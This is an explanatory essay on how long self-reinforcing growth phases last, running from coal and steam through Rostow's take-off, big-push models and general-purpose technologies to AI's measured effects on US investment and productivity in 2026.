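# Self-reinforcing growth phases in economic takeoff and how long they last

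## What makes growth reinforce itself, and how its duration is measured

A self-reinforcing growth phase is a period of unusually fast growth in which advances in different parts of an economy speed each other up. Coal and steam in eighteenth-century Britain are the textbook case. Mines flooded as miners dug deeper, and from the 1710s steam engines pumped the water out. The engines burned coal from the mines they drained, so they needed no railway to bring them fuel, as the blog The Roots of Progress points out. More coal could feed more engines, and a bigger market for engines gave engineers a reason to improve them. Engines' coal consumption fell from 45 pounds per horsepower-hour to 2, according to the economic historian Allen in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*. The early, inefficient engines were economical only where fuel was very cheap. In a lecture under the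 same title, Allen (2010) compared energy prices in six cities in the early 1700s and found the lowest in Newcastle, on the coalfield.

The loop between pumps and coal was real, but it may have been weak. Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, found that annual output grew 12-fold between the 1740s and the 1860s while the real price at the pithead in north-east England rose moderately. Londoners paid nearly half as much in real terms by the end because shipping costs and taxes fell. Deeper seams could have cost far more without better technology, and prices and output alone cannot settle whether they would have. Clark and Jacks therefore looked at rents. Landowners who expected deep coal to become very expensive would have held back their shallow coal or charged high rents for it. In a simulation with steeply rising costs, rents were about ten times as high as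 those landowners actually charged in the 1740s. The published version, Clark and Jacks (2007), attributes the growth of output mainly to demand.

Forecasters of AI face the same uncertainty about a newer loop, in which AI systems help to write the code and run the experiments behind their successors. The loop's effects depend on how long it lasts as well as how fast it runs. At ten times its normal pace, AI research would make five years' worth of ordinary progress in six months and a century's worth in a decade. The duration would therefore affect how much change laws, labour markets and safety research had to adapt to, and how large a lead a laboratory a few months ahead of its rivals would end up with.

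Views of how these phases work and what ends them fall into five groups. The economist Walt Rostow described a take-off, a short, unrepeatable transition from slow growth to sustained industrial growth. Other economists see waves, each starting with a general-purpose technology (one that many industries use and build on, such as steam or electricity) and fading once those industries have absorbed it. Robin Hanson divides the very long record of economic growth into a few modes, each with a roughly steady doubling time much shorter than the one before. In models that link AI, chips and economic output, growth can keep accelerating until it hits an outside limit. In weak-link models, the acceleration stops early because growth is limited by whichever necessary task improves most slowly.

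### Terms

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If a one percent increase in the number of researchers raises the number of discoveries by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a feedback loop as a process in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and measures the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. In an invented example, a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of AI software makes AI systems 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up the discovery of further software gains by 0.3 percent, so the loop's strength is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. When several loops run in parallel, their strengths add.

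Two inputs or technologies are complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other. A mining crew that spends an hour draining and an hour cutting for each ton of coal produces half a ton an hour. A pump that halves the draining time adds a sixth of a ton an hour. If the crew already has tools that cut twice as fast, the same pump adds twice as much, a third of a ton an hour.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In this mine it is one half: if pumping capacity became 10 percent cheaper relative to cutting capacity, an owner minimizing costs would raise the ratio of pumping to cutting capacity by only about 5 percent. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output. Even an infinitely fast pump could at most double the crew's original half ton, because the cutting would still take an hour. Complements do not always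 impose such a limit. If output were instead the square root of the product of pumping and cutting capacity, the elasticity would be exactly one. The two inputs would still raise each other's value, but a 100-fold improvement in pumps alone would raise output tenfold, and another would raise it tenfold again.

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. At 2 percent a year it is about 35 years, and at 7 percent about 10. The economics site VoxEU treats a doubling of output every half-century or less as the mark of industrial growth. It also gives the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of the energy that England and Wales drew from coal. These estimates imply that coal use doubled roughly every 67 years in the first half of the eighteenth century, every 33 years in the second half, and every 24 years in the first half of the nineteenth.

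Catch-up growth comes from adopting methods already used elsewhere, while frontier growth comes from new methods in the leading economy. A country with a quarter of the leader's income per person that grows at 7 percent a year, while the leader grows at 2 percent, catches up in 29 years. After that it has nobody left to copy and must find new methods itself. This matters for comparisons with AI because a long spell of rapid catch-up growth is poor evidence that rapid frontier growth can last as long.

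### The growth equation

Much of the argument over AI and growth turns on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of whatever is growing, dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, and k scales that gain. The exponent r is an elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly gain rises when A rises by one percent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1), and the three cases follow from it.

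When r is below 1, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls; at r = 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. When r equals 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A; at r = 2, it doubles each time A doubles. This is hyperbolic growth, and in the equation A goes to infinity at a finite date.

The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field takes that infinity literally, and treats the date as a sign that some other process must take over before then. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. For instance, if the yearly gain in A is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, the growth rate keeps rising forever, but A is finite at every date. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent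 would therefore not be enough to show that growth is hyperbolic.

Some papers use r for the return to research, which is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the effort behind it. This is easy to confuse with the exponent in the growth equation. In a standard model of research, the yearly gain in A is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is research effort, λ (lambda) is below one if researchers get in one another's way, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does the research, so that L grows in step with A, the exponent in the growth equation is 1 + λ − β, while the return to research is λ/β. Both are above 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the exponent is 1.25 and the return to research is 2. If k = 0.1 and A starts at 1, using 2 as the exponent by mistake predicts that A becomes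 infinite after 10 years, while the correct exponent gives 40 years.

### How much a higher ceiling adds

Headroom is the factor by which something can still grow before it reaches a ceiling. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, software that already runs at 50 percent of the best possible efficiency has a headroom of two, or one doubling. How much longer a phase lasts when it has more headroom depends almost entirely on r.

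Ord calculates the time needed to reach any level by adding up the time each small gain takes, which is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that point. If k is 0.1 a year and A starts at 1, growth begins at 10 percent a year in every case.

| Exponent | Years to grow 100-fold | Years to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 180 | 1,980 |
| r = 1 | 46 | 92 |
| r = 2 | 9.9 | 9.999 |

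The second column allows a hundred times more room for growth than the first. This adds 1,800 years to the slow phase, 46 years to the exponential phase, and about 36 days to the hyperbolic phase. How far chips or software can still improve therefore greatly affects how long a phase of slowing growth lasts, but barely affects how long a hyperbolic phase lasts. It still affects the level the hyperbolic phase reaches, because those 36 days include a further 100-fold increase.

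In the table A simply runs until it hits a wall. Real processes more often slow down on the approach, and the simplest description of that is the logistic curve, which is exponential growth with a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Halfway to the ceiling, the growth rate has dropped to half of k, and near the ceiling growth almost stops. With k at 0.1 and a ceiling of 100, A takes 46 years to grow from 1 to 50, compared with 39 without a ceiling, and 68 years to reach 90, compared with 45. Hyperbolic growth can level off in the same way. Ord models this by subtracting a term that is negligible at first and eventually cancels the rest. A hyperbola may then fit only a few years of the curve but still cover most of the total increase.

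### Years, doublings and total growth

The length of a growth phase is commonly given in years, in doublings, or as a total growth factor, meaning the final level divided by the first. Doublings and the growth factor contain the same information (ten doublings make a factor of about 1,000), so they always rank two phases in the same order. Ranking the phases by years can give a different order.

Coal use in England and Wales grew about 244-fold between the 1560s and the 1850s, according to VoxEU's figures, which is nearly 8 doublings in some 290 years. One measure of progress in AI software is the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut this time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years. The coal phase lasted some forty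 times as many years but included fewer doublings.

The comparison also shows that a count of doublings depends on what is measured, and neither terajoules of coal nor algorithmic efficiency measures economic output. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved by roughly equal steps in Elo points, the usual rating scale for players. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs' odds of beating a player of fixed strength have improved exponentially. Changing the scale can turn a few doublings into dozens without changing the number of years they took. Inflation-adjusted output at least puts steam, electricity and AI on one scale, which is the reason to count doublings of output wherever the data allow it.

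### When acceleration ends and when fast growth ends

Even once the measure of growth is chosen, a phase can have two end dates. Acceleration ends when the growth rate stops rising, but fast growth continues until the rate falls back towards its earlier level, which can be much later. Ord describes a possible AI explosion in which growth first accelerates as machines take over research and the generation time (the time for one full turn of the feedback loop) shrinks. Once the loop can get no faster, growth continues at a high, steady rate until capability nears a ceiling.

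Most of the growth may well come after the acceleration ends. Suppose the growth rate climbs evenly from 10 to 100 percent a year over five years, then stays there for another ten. With continuous compounding, as in the equations above, the economy doubles about 4 times in the accelerating years and about 14 times in the steady years. A forecaster who assumed the phase ended when the acceleration did would miss more than three quarters of the doublings.

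Acceleration can also end because the feedback weakens. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities change as a technology advances, so a loop that is strong enough to accelerate growth now may later be too weak to do so. They call the result a growth spurt. If the exponent r drifts down from 1.2 to 0.8, the growth rate peaks when r passes 1. Logistic growth never accelerates in percentage terms, but with k at 0.1, a starting level of 1 and a ceiling of 10,000, its growth rate stays above 5 percent a year for 92 years.

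## The view that a take-off is a single move from one stable state to another

The oldest account of self-reinforcing growth treats it as a move from one stable state to another. A poor farming economy stays poor because no investor can profit from opening the only modern factory. Once an economy has industrialized, it stays that way because each factory can sell to the workers of all the others. Growth is unusually fast only during the move.

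Paul Rosenstein-Rodan gave this idea its classic form in London during the Second World War, while planning for the reconstruction of the countries between Germany, Russia and Italy. In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) assumed that 20 to 25 million of the region's 100 to 110 million people had little or no useful work on the land. If 20,000 of them took jobs in a large shoe factory, they would spend most of their wages on other goods, such as bread, clothes and furniture, so the factory would have to sell most of its shoes to people whose incomes had not changed. If a million people took jobs across industries that made most of what workers buy, each industry's workers would be customers for the others, and the risk of not finding buyers would largely disappear.

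No single investor could collect the benefits that a new factory brought to others. Rosenstein-Rodan therefore wanted to plan the region's new industries as if they were one huge firm, which he provisionally called the Eastern European Industrial Trust. The trust would also pay for training, which private employers neglect because a trained worker can leave for another firm.

Rosenstein-Rodan later put more weight on infrastructure. In his retrospective essay *Natura Facit Saltum*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1984) asked why the textile mills of the early nineteenth century went up in Lancashire when Indian wages were less than half the English level. He answered that a mill in Bombay would also have needed a bridge, a road or a railway. Such works could pay for themselves if they served fifty factories, but they cost far too much for one, since a bridge cannot be built small enough for only a hundred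 crossings a day.

These ideas, which economists call the big push, soon became the orthodoxy of post-war development economics, according to Alacevich (2019). Rosenstein-Rodan also had a rough idea of how long the process would take. He thought that foreign capital might raise the share of surplus rural workers employed within ten years of the war from a fifth to a half. Once the region had industrialized, he thought, ordinary private incentives might be enough to keep it going. He distinguished this catch-up growth from nineteenth-century industrialization, which was driven by new technology.

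### Rostow's take-off

Walt Rostow named this transition the "take-off" in a 1956 article. In the reprint, *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth* (Rostow, 1971), he describes it as "a relatively brief time interval of two or three decades", after which growth is more or less automatic. He set three conditions. Net investment had to rise from 5 percent of national income or less to more than 10 percent. At least one substantial manufacturing industry had to grow fast. The country also needed political and social institutions, either existing or quick to emerge, that would spread the expansion to the rest of the economy.

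The industries that led take-off differed between countries. Rostow (1959), in *The Stages of Economic Growth*, named cotton textiles in Britain and New England, railways in France, Germany, Russia, Canada and the United States as a whole, and timber and railways in Sweden. He also gave approximate dates for what he called maturity, when a country had applied the modern technology of the day to most of its resources. The table lists these dates beside the take-off dates from the 1956 article.

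| Country | Take-off | Length in years | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 19 | 1850 |
| France | 1830–1860 | 30 | 1910 |
| United States | 1843–1860 | 17 | 1900 |
| Germany | 1850–1873 | 23 | 1910 |
| Sweden | 1868–1890 | 22 | 1930 |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 22 | 1940 |
| Russia | 1890–1914 | 24 | 1950 |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | 18 | 1950 |

Rostow noticed that economies reached maturity about sixty years after take-off began, and admitted that he could not explain why. The gap varies more than he suggested, from 54 years in Canada to 80 in France in the table.

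The length of the take-off is partly a matter of definition. Earlier industrial surges had come to nothing in some countries. To count as a take-off, a surge had to survive shocks, with investors moving their money into new uses and growth resuming afterwards. Rostow gave this requirement as his reason for defining the take-off as lasting about two decades. The figure is therefore more a judgement about how long an economy needs to show that it can sustain growth than a finding about how long rapid change usually lasts.

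The investment condition allows a rough estimate of how many times output doubles during a take-off. In the simplest growth arithmetic, an economy's growth rate is the share of income it invests divided by the capital needed for each extra unit of yearly output. Rosenstein-Rodan put that ratio at about 3 for India in the 1950s. At that ratio, investing 5 percent of income gives growth of 1.7 percent a year and a doubling time of 42 years, while investing 10 percent gives 3.3 percent and 21 years. If the growth rate climbed evenly from the lower rate to the higher over two or three decades, output would double about once. After Rostow's take-off, growth would stop accelerating but continue at the higher rate.

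### When an economy can rest in either state

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, worked out the conditions under which the same economy, with the same people and the same known techniques, could settle in either of two states. Neither Rosenstein-Rodan nor Rostow had shown that this was possible. The model economy has many sectors, each making one good, and consumers spend an equal share of their income on each good. Anyone can make a good by a craft technique, with which one worker makes one unit. In every sector one firm also knows a modern technique. This technique has a fixed cost, the workers needed to set it up, but after that each worker makes more than one unit. Competition from craft producers stops the firm from raising its price. The firm has no reason to cut its price either, because consumers would still spend the same total on its good.

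In an invented example, each sector has 100 workers, the craft wage is 1, the price is 1 per unit, and a modern technique lets each worker make 2 units. Modernizing has a fixed cost of 60 workers. A firm that modernizes alone can sell 100 units, but it must pay 60 workers to set up and 50 to produce, so it loses 10. If every sector modernizes, only 40 workers in each are left for production. They make 80 units while the firm pays 100 in wages, so it loses 20, which is worse than modernizing alone. If the fixed cost is 40 workers instead, a lone firm earns 10 and needs no push.

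This simplest version therefore has only one outcome for any given fixed cost. A modern firm enlarges the market for others only by paying out profits, which its owners spend. A firm that loses money shrinks that market, so loss-making firms cannot make one another profitable. Murphy and colleagues point out that the big-push literature of the 1940s and 1950s stated its conditions too loosely.

Two outcomes become possible if factories have to pay more than craft work does, for instance because people dislike factory work. Suppose the factory wage is 1.5 and the fixed cost is 20 workers, with the other numbers unchanged. A lone firm again sells 100 units, but it employs 70 workers, pays them 105 and loses 5, so nobody modernizes. If every sector modernizes, 80 workers in each make 160 units, the wage bill is 150, and each firm earns 10. A factory can now lose money and still enlarge the market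 for everyone else, because the lone firm pays its workers 35 more than they would have earned in craft work, which far outweighs its loss of 5.

With the same figures, half of the sectors must modernize together for factories to break even. Beyond that point each new factory makes a profit, so the remaining sectors can follow without help. However, with these wages and techniques, two outcomes exist only if the fixed cost is in a narrow range, between about 17 and 25 workers. If it is lower, a lone factory can make money, and if it is higher, all factories lose money even when they act together.

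A delay between building and producing can have the same effect as higher wages. With the fixed cost again at 60 and the craft wage at 1, a lone firm that builds in one period and produces in the next still loses 10. If all firms build, every worker makes 2 units in the second period, income per sector reaches 200, and each firm earns 100 on its sales, or 40 after the cost of building. But households must accept less consumption in the first period, when only 40 workers per sector make consumer goods. If they insisted on steadier consumption, interest rates would rise and could wipe out the profit.

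The third mechanism that can produce two outcomes is shared infrastructure, as with the Bombay mill. Each new factory that would use a railway helps to pay its fixed cost, which makes the railway more likely to be built. Unlike the mechanisms that rely on wages or timing, this one works even in a country that trades freely, where a shoe factory can export as much as it likes and hardly depends on its neighbours to buy shoes.

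Murphy and colleagues answer the objection about trade with figures from the economist Hollis Chenery and his co-authors on economies that grew quickly between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. In countries with more than 20 million people, domestic demand accounted for 72 to 74 percent of the increase in industrial output. Even in South Korea, which exported heavily, the share was 53 percent between 1955 and 1973. These figures show that the home market mattered a great deal in practice. They do not show whether firms could have sold more abroad if home demand had been weaker, and the theory depends on their being unable to.

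### What the model implies about duration

The version with higher factory wages does not specify how long the switch takes, but it fixes the size of the gain. In the example, income per sector rises from 100 to 160, about two-thirds of a doubling. Spread over twenty years, that adds 2.4 percent a year to growth, and over ten years 4.8 percent. Growth from this source stops when the last sector has modernized, since nothing in the model improves the modern technique.

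A larger gap between the old and new techniques leaves room for more doublings. If each modern worker made 10 units and the fixed cost were 60 workers, a lone factory would still lose 5, but a complete switch would raise income fourfold, or two doublings. The length of the phase in years depends on how fast people can build factories, train workers and move to towns. Once the phase ends, growth has to come from ordinary sources, such as population, saving and new inventions.

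In Rostow's account, take-off permanently raises an economy's growth rate, whereas the switch in the model raises only its level of income. The continued growth has to come from outside the model, and Rostow attributed it to the steady flow of inventions since the Scientific Revolution. But he also believed that every industry slows down as it ages. Looking back in *Development: The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period*, Rostow (1984) described sustained growth as a race to bring in new industries while the old leaders lose speed. This implies that growth can falter if new industries don't arrive in time, which fits badly with his earlier claim that growth after take-off is more or less automatic. In *W.W. Rostow's Theory of Economic Growth*, a study of the Canadian case, Finch (1965) called the suggestion of automatic growth dangerous and, on the historical evidence, false.

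### The missing jump in investment

Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of modern national accounting, made the most damaging objection to Rostow's dates. At a 1960 conference on the take-off, he checked Rostow's investment condition against the available national accounts. Investment had generally risen as a share of income, but gradually, and he could not find the doubling within two or three decades that Rostow's theory required. In the published paper, *Notes on the Take-Off* (Kuznets, 1963), he also regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from earlier kinds.

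Kuznets had little data for the earliest cases. The economic historian Broadberry notes that even in 1966, Kuznets's published estimates of national income before 1850 covered only Britain, France and the United States, and those before 1839 covered only Britain. Such sparse data make a sudden jump in the late eighteenth century hard to confirm or rule out. Kuznets's case was stronger for countries that industrialized later, because the figures were better.

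Rostow answered his critics in the introduction to the conference volume, writing that the rise in investment was at least as much a result of earlier growth in particular industries as a cause of growth. A new industry can expand very fast without showing up in national totals. One that makes up 2 percent of output and grows by 10 percent a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to national growth. Rostow had already called the investment criterion "essentially tautological" in 1959.

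The reply is reasonable, but it sets aside investment, the only one of Rostow's conditions that gave a clear way to date a take-off from national accounts. Without it, the start and end depend on a historian's judgement about which industries were leading and when a society had changed enough. At the conference, the economist Robert Solow asked Rostow for the rules of behaviour, parameters and starting conditions that would define a take-off. Rostow responded that the problem might have no complete solution, because growth also depends on politics and on the supply of entrepreneurs. His theory is therefore loose enough to fit a take-off of either twenty or fifty years.

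### Did coordinated pushes have lasting effects?

Another way to test the idea of two stable states is to see what happens when a temporary push ends, such as a program of subsidies. If the economy has moved to a new state, the gains should outlast the subsidies.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933, brought dams, cheap electricity and roads to one of the poorest regions of the United States. At the programme's peak in the early 1950s, federal transfers were worth about a tenth of a typical household's income there, and by 1960 they had almost ended. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti, in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2014), compared the valley's counties with those in regions where politicians had proposed similar authorities but Congress never approved them. Between 1940 and 1960, employment in both farming and manufacturing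 grew roughly 10 percentage points a decade faster in the valley. After 1960 the farming gains reversed, but manufacturing employment kept growing faster than in the comparison counties for another four decades, by only about 3 percentage points a decade.

A move to a more industrial state would look roughly like that, with a fast phase of some twenty years followed by a slower one in which the gains persisted. But some of the persistence may reflect durable infrastructure, since the dams and power lines were still there in 2000. The total effect was also modest, as the difference in manufacturing employment compounds to about half a doubling over sixty years.

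Kline and Moretti also estimated that the infrastructure itself raised national manufacturing productivity by enough to cover the programme's costs. The benefits of having factories close together did not add to the national total, because the valley gained them at the expense of other places. They found no sign of a threshold above which an extra factory helps its neighbours much more than it would elsewhere. A region can therefore keep its gains for decades without the national economy moving to a better state.

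South Korea made a national push from 1973 to 1979, when Park Chung-hee's government directed cheap credit and tax breaks to heavy industries such as steel, shipbuilding, machinery and petrochemicals. His successors dropped much of the programme after his assassination. In *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), Nathan Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The targeted industries expanded faster, and the gap lasted after the support ended. Industries that bought their products also benefited, which is consistent with Rosenstein-Rodan's argument about complementary industries. Some of the gains appeared only after 1979, so the economy took longer to respond than the six years the subsidies lasted.

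A comparison between industries cannot show how much the whole economy gained, since the favoured ones may have drawn capital and workers away from the others. Jaedo Choi and Younghun Shim addressed this in a 2024 paper with the same main title as Murphy and colleagues' article. They used records of Korean firms' contracts for foreign technology to compare firms that obtained the technology with firms whose contracts fell through because of the foreign partner. The adopters did better, nearby firms also benefited, and firms were more likely to adopt if others in the area already had.

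Choi and Shim built these estimates into a model of the Korean economy that can have two long-run states. In their calculations, the temporary subsidies moved Korea permanently to the more industrial one. This is the closest recent evidence comes to showing a national big push, but the second state exists only in the model, and nobody can observe how Korea would have developed without the subsidies. Korea's growth was also catch-up growth, since the technology in those contracts was already in use abroad, mostly in Japan and the United States.

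## The view that growth comes in waves, each set off by one broadly useful technology

Rostow thought that sustained growth depended on a steady supply of new leading industries, but he had no theory of what created them. In the 1990s several economists proposed one, based on general-purpose technologies. Each of these technologies can set off its own wave of growth, so an economy can go through many fast phases.

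Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in a 1995 article, with semiconductors as the main example. Better chips make it worthwhile to invent products that use them, from hearing aids to machine tools. Each new product enlarges the market for chips, so chip makers spend more on improving them.

A technology's maker and its users each have more reason to invest if they expect the other to, so both may fail to invest. Suppose 20 industries could each redesign their products around a chip at a cost of 4. With today's chip, a redesign is worth only 3. A better chip would make it worth 8, of which the chip maker could collect 2.5 through its price, leaving the industry 5.5. Developing the better chip costs 30, so the maker needs more than 12 customers. If everyone expects the others to act, all 20 industries redesign, the maker collects 50, and everybody gains.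 If nobody expects this, the industries don't redesign and the maker doesn't develop the chip. This is the coordination problem of the big push, but it recurs with every new technology. One large early buyer can solve it, as the American military and space programmes did in the early 1960s by buying nearly all of the first integrated circuits.

### Why output can stall first

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, modelled the delay between a technology's arrival and its effect on growth. In the model, a new core technology is of little use until people have developed enough complements for it. *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth* explains that, in this model, complements made for the previous technology do not fit the new one. Some workers therefore leave production in the first stage to develop complements while firms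 keep using the old technology, and output stalls or falls. Growth comes in the second stage, after firms switch to the new technology.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each make 1 unit a year with steam-driven machines. Then 15 of them leave to develop complements for electric motors, and they finish one a year. A worker with an electric motor makes 0.5 units a year, plus 0.1 for every complement that exists. For five years electricity is no better than steam, and output is 85. Firms then switch, and output passes its old level of 100 when the seventh complement is ready. If the fifteenth is the last one worth making, the developers go back to production and output settles at 200. Output has doubled once in fifteen years, but for the first seven it was below its starting level, which would have looked like a slump.

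The number of complements worth making determines how many doublings the wave contains. How many years the wave lasts depends on how fast people can develop those complements.

### Steam, electricity and computers

Steam raised productivity growth only after a long delay, and then by a rather small amount. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Nicholas Crafts measured its effect by growth accounting. This method adds the growth of the capital that embodies a technology, weighted by that capital's share of national income, to efficiency gains in the services the technology provides. He estimated that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. It then added 0.2 points a year from 1830 to 1850, 0.4 from 1850 to 1870 and 0.3 from 1870 to 1910.

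The peak came at least eighty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. In 1830 British industry still drew about as much power from water as from steam. Steam affected most of the economy only after engineers had developed high-pressure engines, which burned less coal, and companies had built railways and steamships around them. Between 1830 and 1910 steam's contributions add up to about a third of a doubling. The loop between pumps and coal mines ran for more than a century before it made much difference to the national figures.

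Electricity took about forty years to become the main source of mechanical power in American factories. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of that power, as Paul David recounts in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share passed half only in the early 1920s. In an older factory, one steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little fuel.

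The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Builders could then put up light, single-storey factories, managers could arrange machines in the order the work was done, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners would scrap a working mill for these advantages, so the new layout spread mainly as companies built new plants. In the 1920s productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before. David found that the growth of motor capacity could statistically account for about half of this acceleration.

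The delay was shorter with computers, and so was the surge in productivity growth. Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. In 1987 Robert Solow could still joke that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, by nearly 3 percent from then until 2004, and by about 1.5 percent afterwards. Chip prices had fallen very quickly in the 1990s, and retailers, wholesalers and banks had reorganized their work around computers.

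The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008 and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. In his view, the reorganization had given firms a large one-time gain. On the weak-link account, growth slowed instead because of the tasks that computers did not speed up. Few people predicted the slowdown. In their January 2005 paper *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau cited the continuing spread of computers and their falling prices as reasons for optimism about growth.

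Robert Gordon regards the computing surge as small compared with what he calls "one big wave" of growth. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculates that American output per hour grew by 1.8 percent a year between 1870 and 1920, 2.8 percent between 1920 and 1970, and 1.6 percent between 1970 and 2014. He attributes the wave to a cluster of inventions, mostly from the late nineteenth century, that included electricity, the internal combustion engine, modern chemicals and the telephone. The Depression and the Second World War also contributed, because higher wages pushed firms to save labour and firms learned how to do so from war production. He argues that by 1970 Americans had built most of the highways, appliances and air conditioning that made the original inventions valuable.

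| Technology | Starting point | Surge | Lag in years | Length in years | Extra productivity, in doublings | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1830–1910 | 61 | 80 | 0.35 | Most uses filled; electricity and oil took over |
| Electricity and engines (US) | Edison's station, 1882 | 1920–1970 | 38 | 50 | 0.7 | Main complements in place |
| Computing (US) | Microprocessor, 1971 | 1995–2004 | 24 | 9 | 0.2 | One-time reorganization complete |

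The extra doublings measure steam's own contribution in the first row and growth above the earlier trend in the other two. Output per hour doubled twice during Gordon's wave, the largest on record, but it would have doubled about 1.3 times at the earlier pace, so the wave added less than one doubling.

The lags get shorter down the table, but this is weak evidence that the lag for AI will be even shorter, because each lag depends heavily on which invention is chosen as its starting point. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would add 57 years to the lag for steam, and counting from the first commercial computers of 1951 would add 20 years to the lag for computing.

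### Investment that the statistics miss

Official figures may also misdate these surges. In a paper on what they call the productivity J-curve, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that general-purpose technologies require large investments that statisticians often fail to record. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) stresses the same point in discussing their work. National accounts include machines, software and formal research, but mostly leave out the time firms spend training staff and redesigning how they work.

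The J-curve concerns total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the electric-motor example, measured output falls from 100 to 85 while 15 workers develop complements. If statisticians counted those complements as investment and valued them at what the workers could otherwise have made, output would still be 100, so productivity has not actually fallen. After fifteen years the firms own complements that cost 225 units. At a return of 10 percent a year, about 22 of the 100 extra units of output are income from that unrecorded capital. Statisticians who don't know the capital exists attribute all 100 to higher productivity. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first and later rises too fast, tracing a J.

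Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent above the official level if the unrecorded investments that went with computer hardware and software were counted. The figures behind the 2004 end date may therefore have missed much of what the economy gained from computers.

### AI in the figures of late 2026

AI has so far affected American investment far more clearly than productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment is about 2.5 percent of GDP, or about $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Yet in a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, mainly because about three quarters of the extra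 equipment and construction came from abroad. The simulation covers only the demand created by the boom, not any gains from using AI, which Furman believes are starting to appear but considers small and debatable.

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate was 3.6 percent. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, links the revision to GDP growth being revised up from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. At 4.9 percent a year, productivity would double in under fifteen years.

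But a single quarter is weak evidence. The rate in the second quarter was 2.1 percent, and the gain over the whole year was 2.4 percent. Revisions can also be large. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent. By December it was calling 4.9 percent the highest rate since 2020, so it must have lowered the earlier figure.

Longer averages are more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. The recent rate is lower than during the computing surge, and part of the improvement came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appears small and that the recent pickup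 probably reflects earlier causes. The team completed most of its analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. Manufacturing, where electrification had its most visible effect, has contributed almost nothing, as its productivity has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

If firms had matched every extra dollar of data-centre spending with a dollar of unrecorded training and reorganization, true output would be about 1.3 percent above the measured level, and official figures would have missed roughly 0.6 percentage points of growth a year since mid-2024. A J-curve effect of that size could hide the start of a wave like computing, but it is far too small to hide growth of 10 or 30 percent a year.

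Firms seem to be short of complements. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. When firms used AI agents, code review became the bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Gains were similarly limited when firms used a large motor to drive the old shafts, because they had improved one step and left the rest of the process alone. Use of generative AI is also uneven. In a national survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026) found that workers used it in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of workers did.

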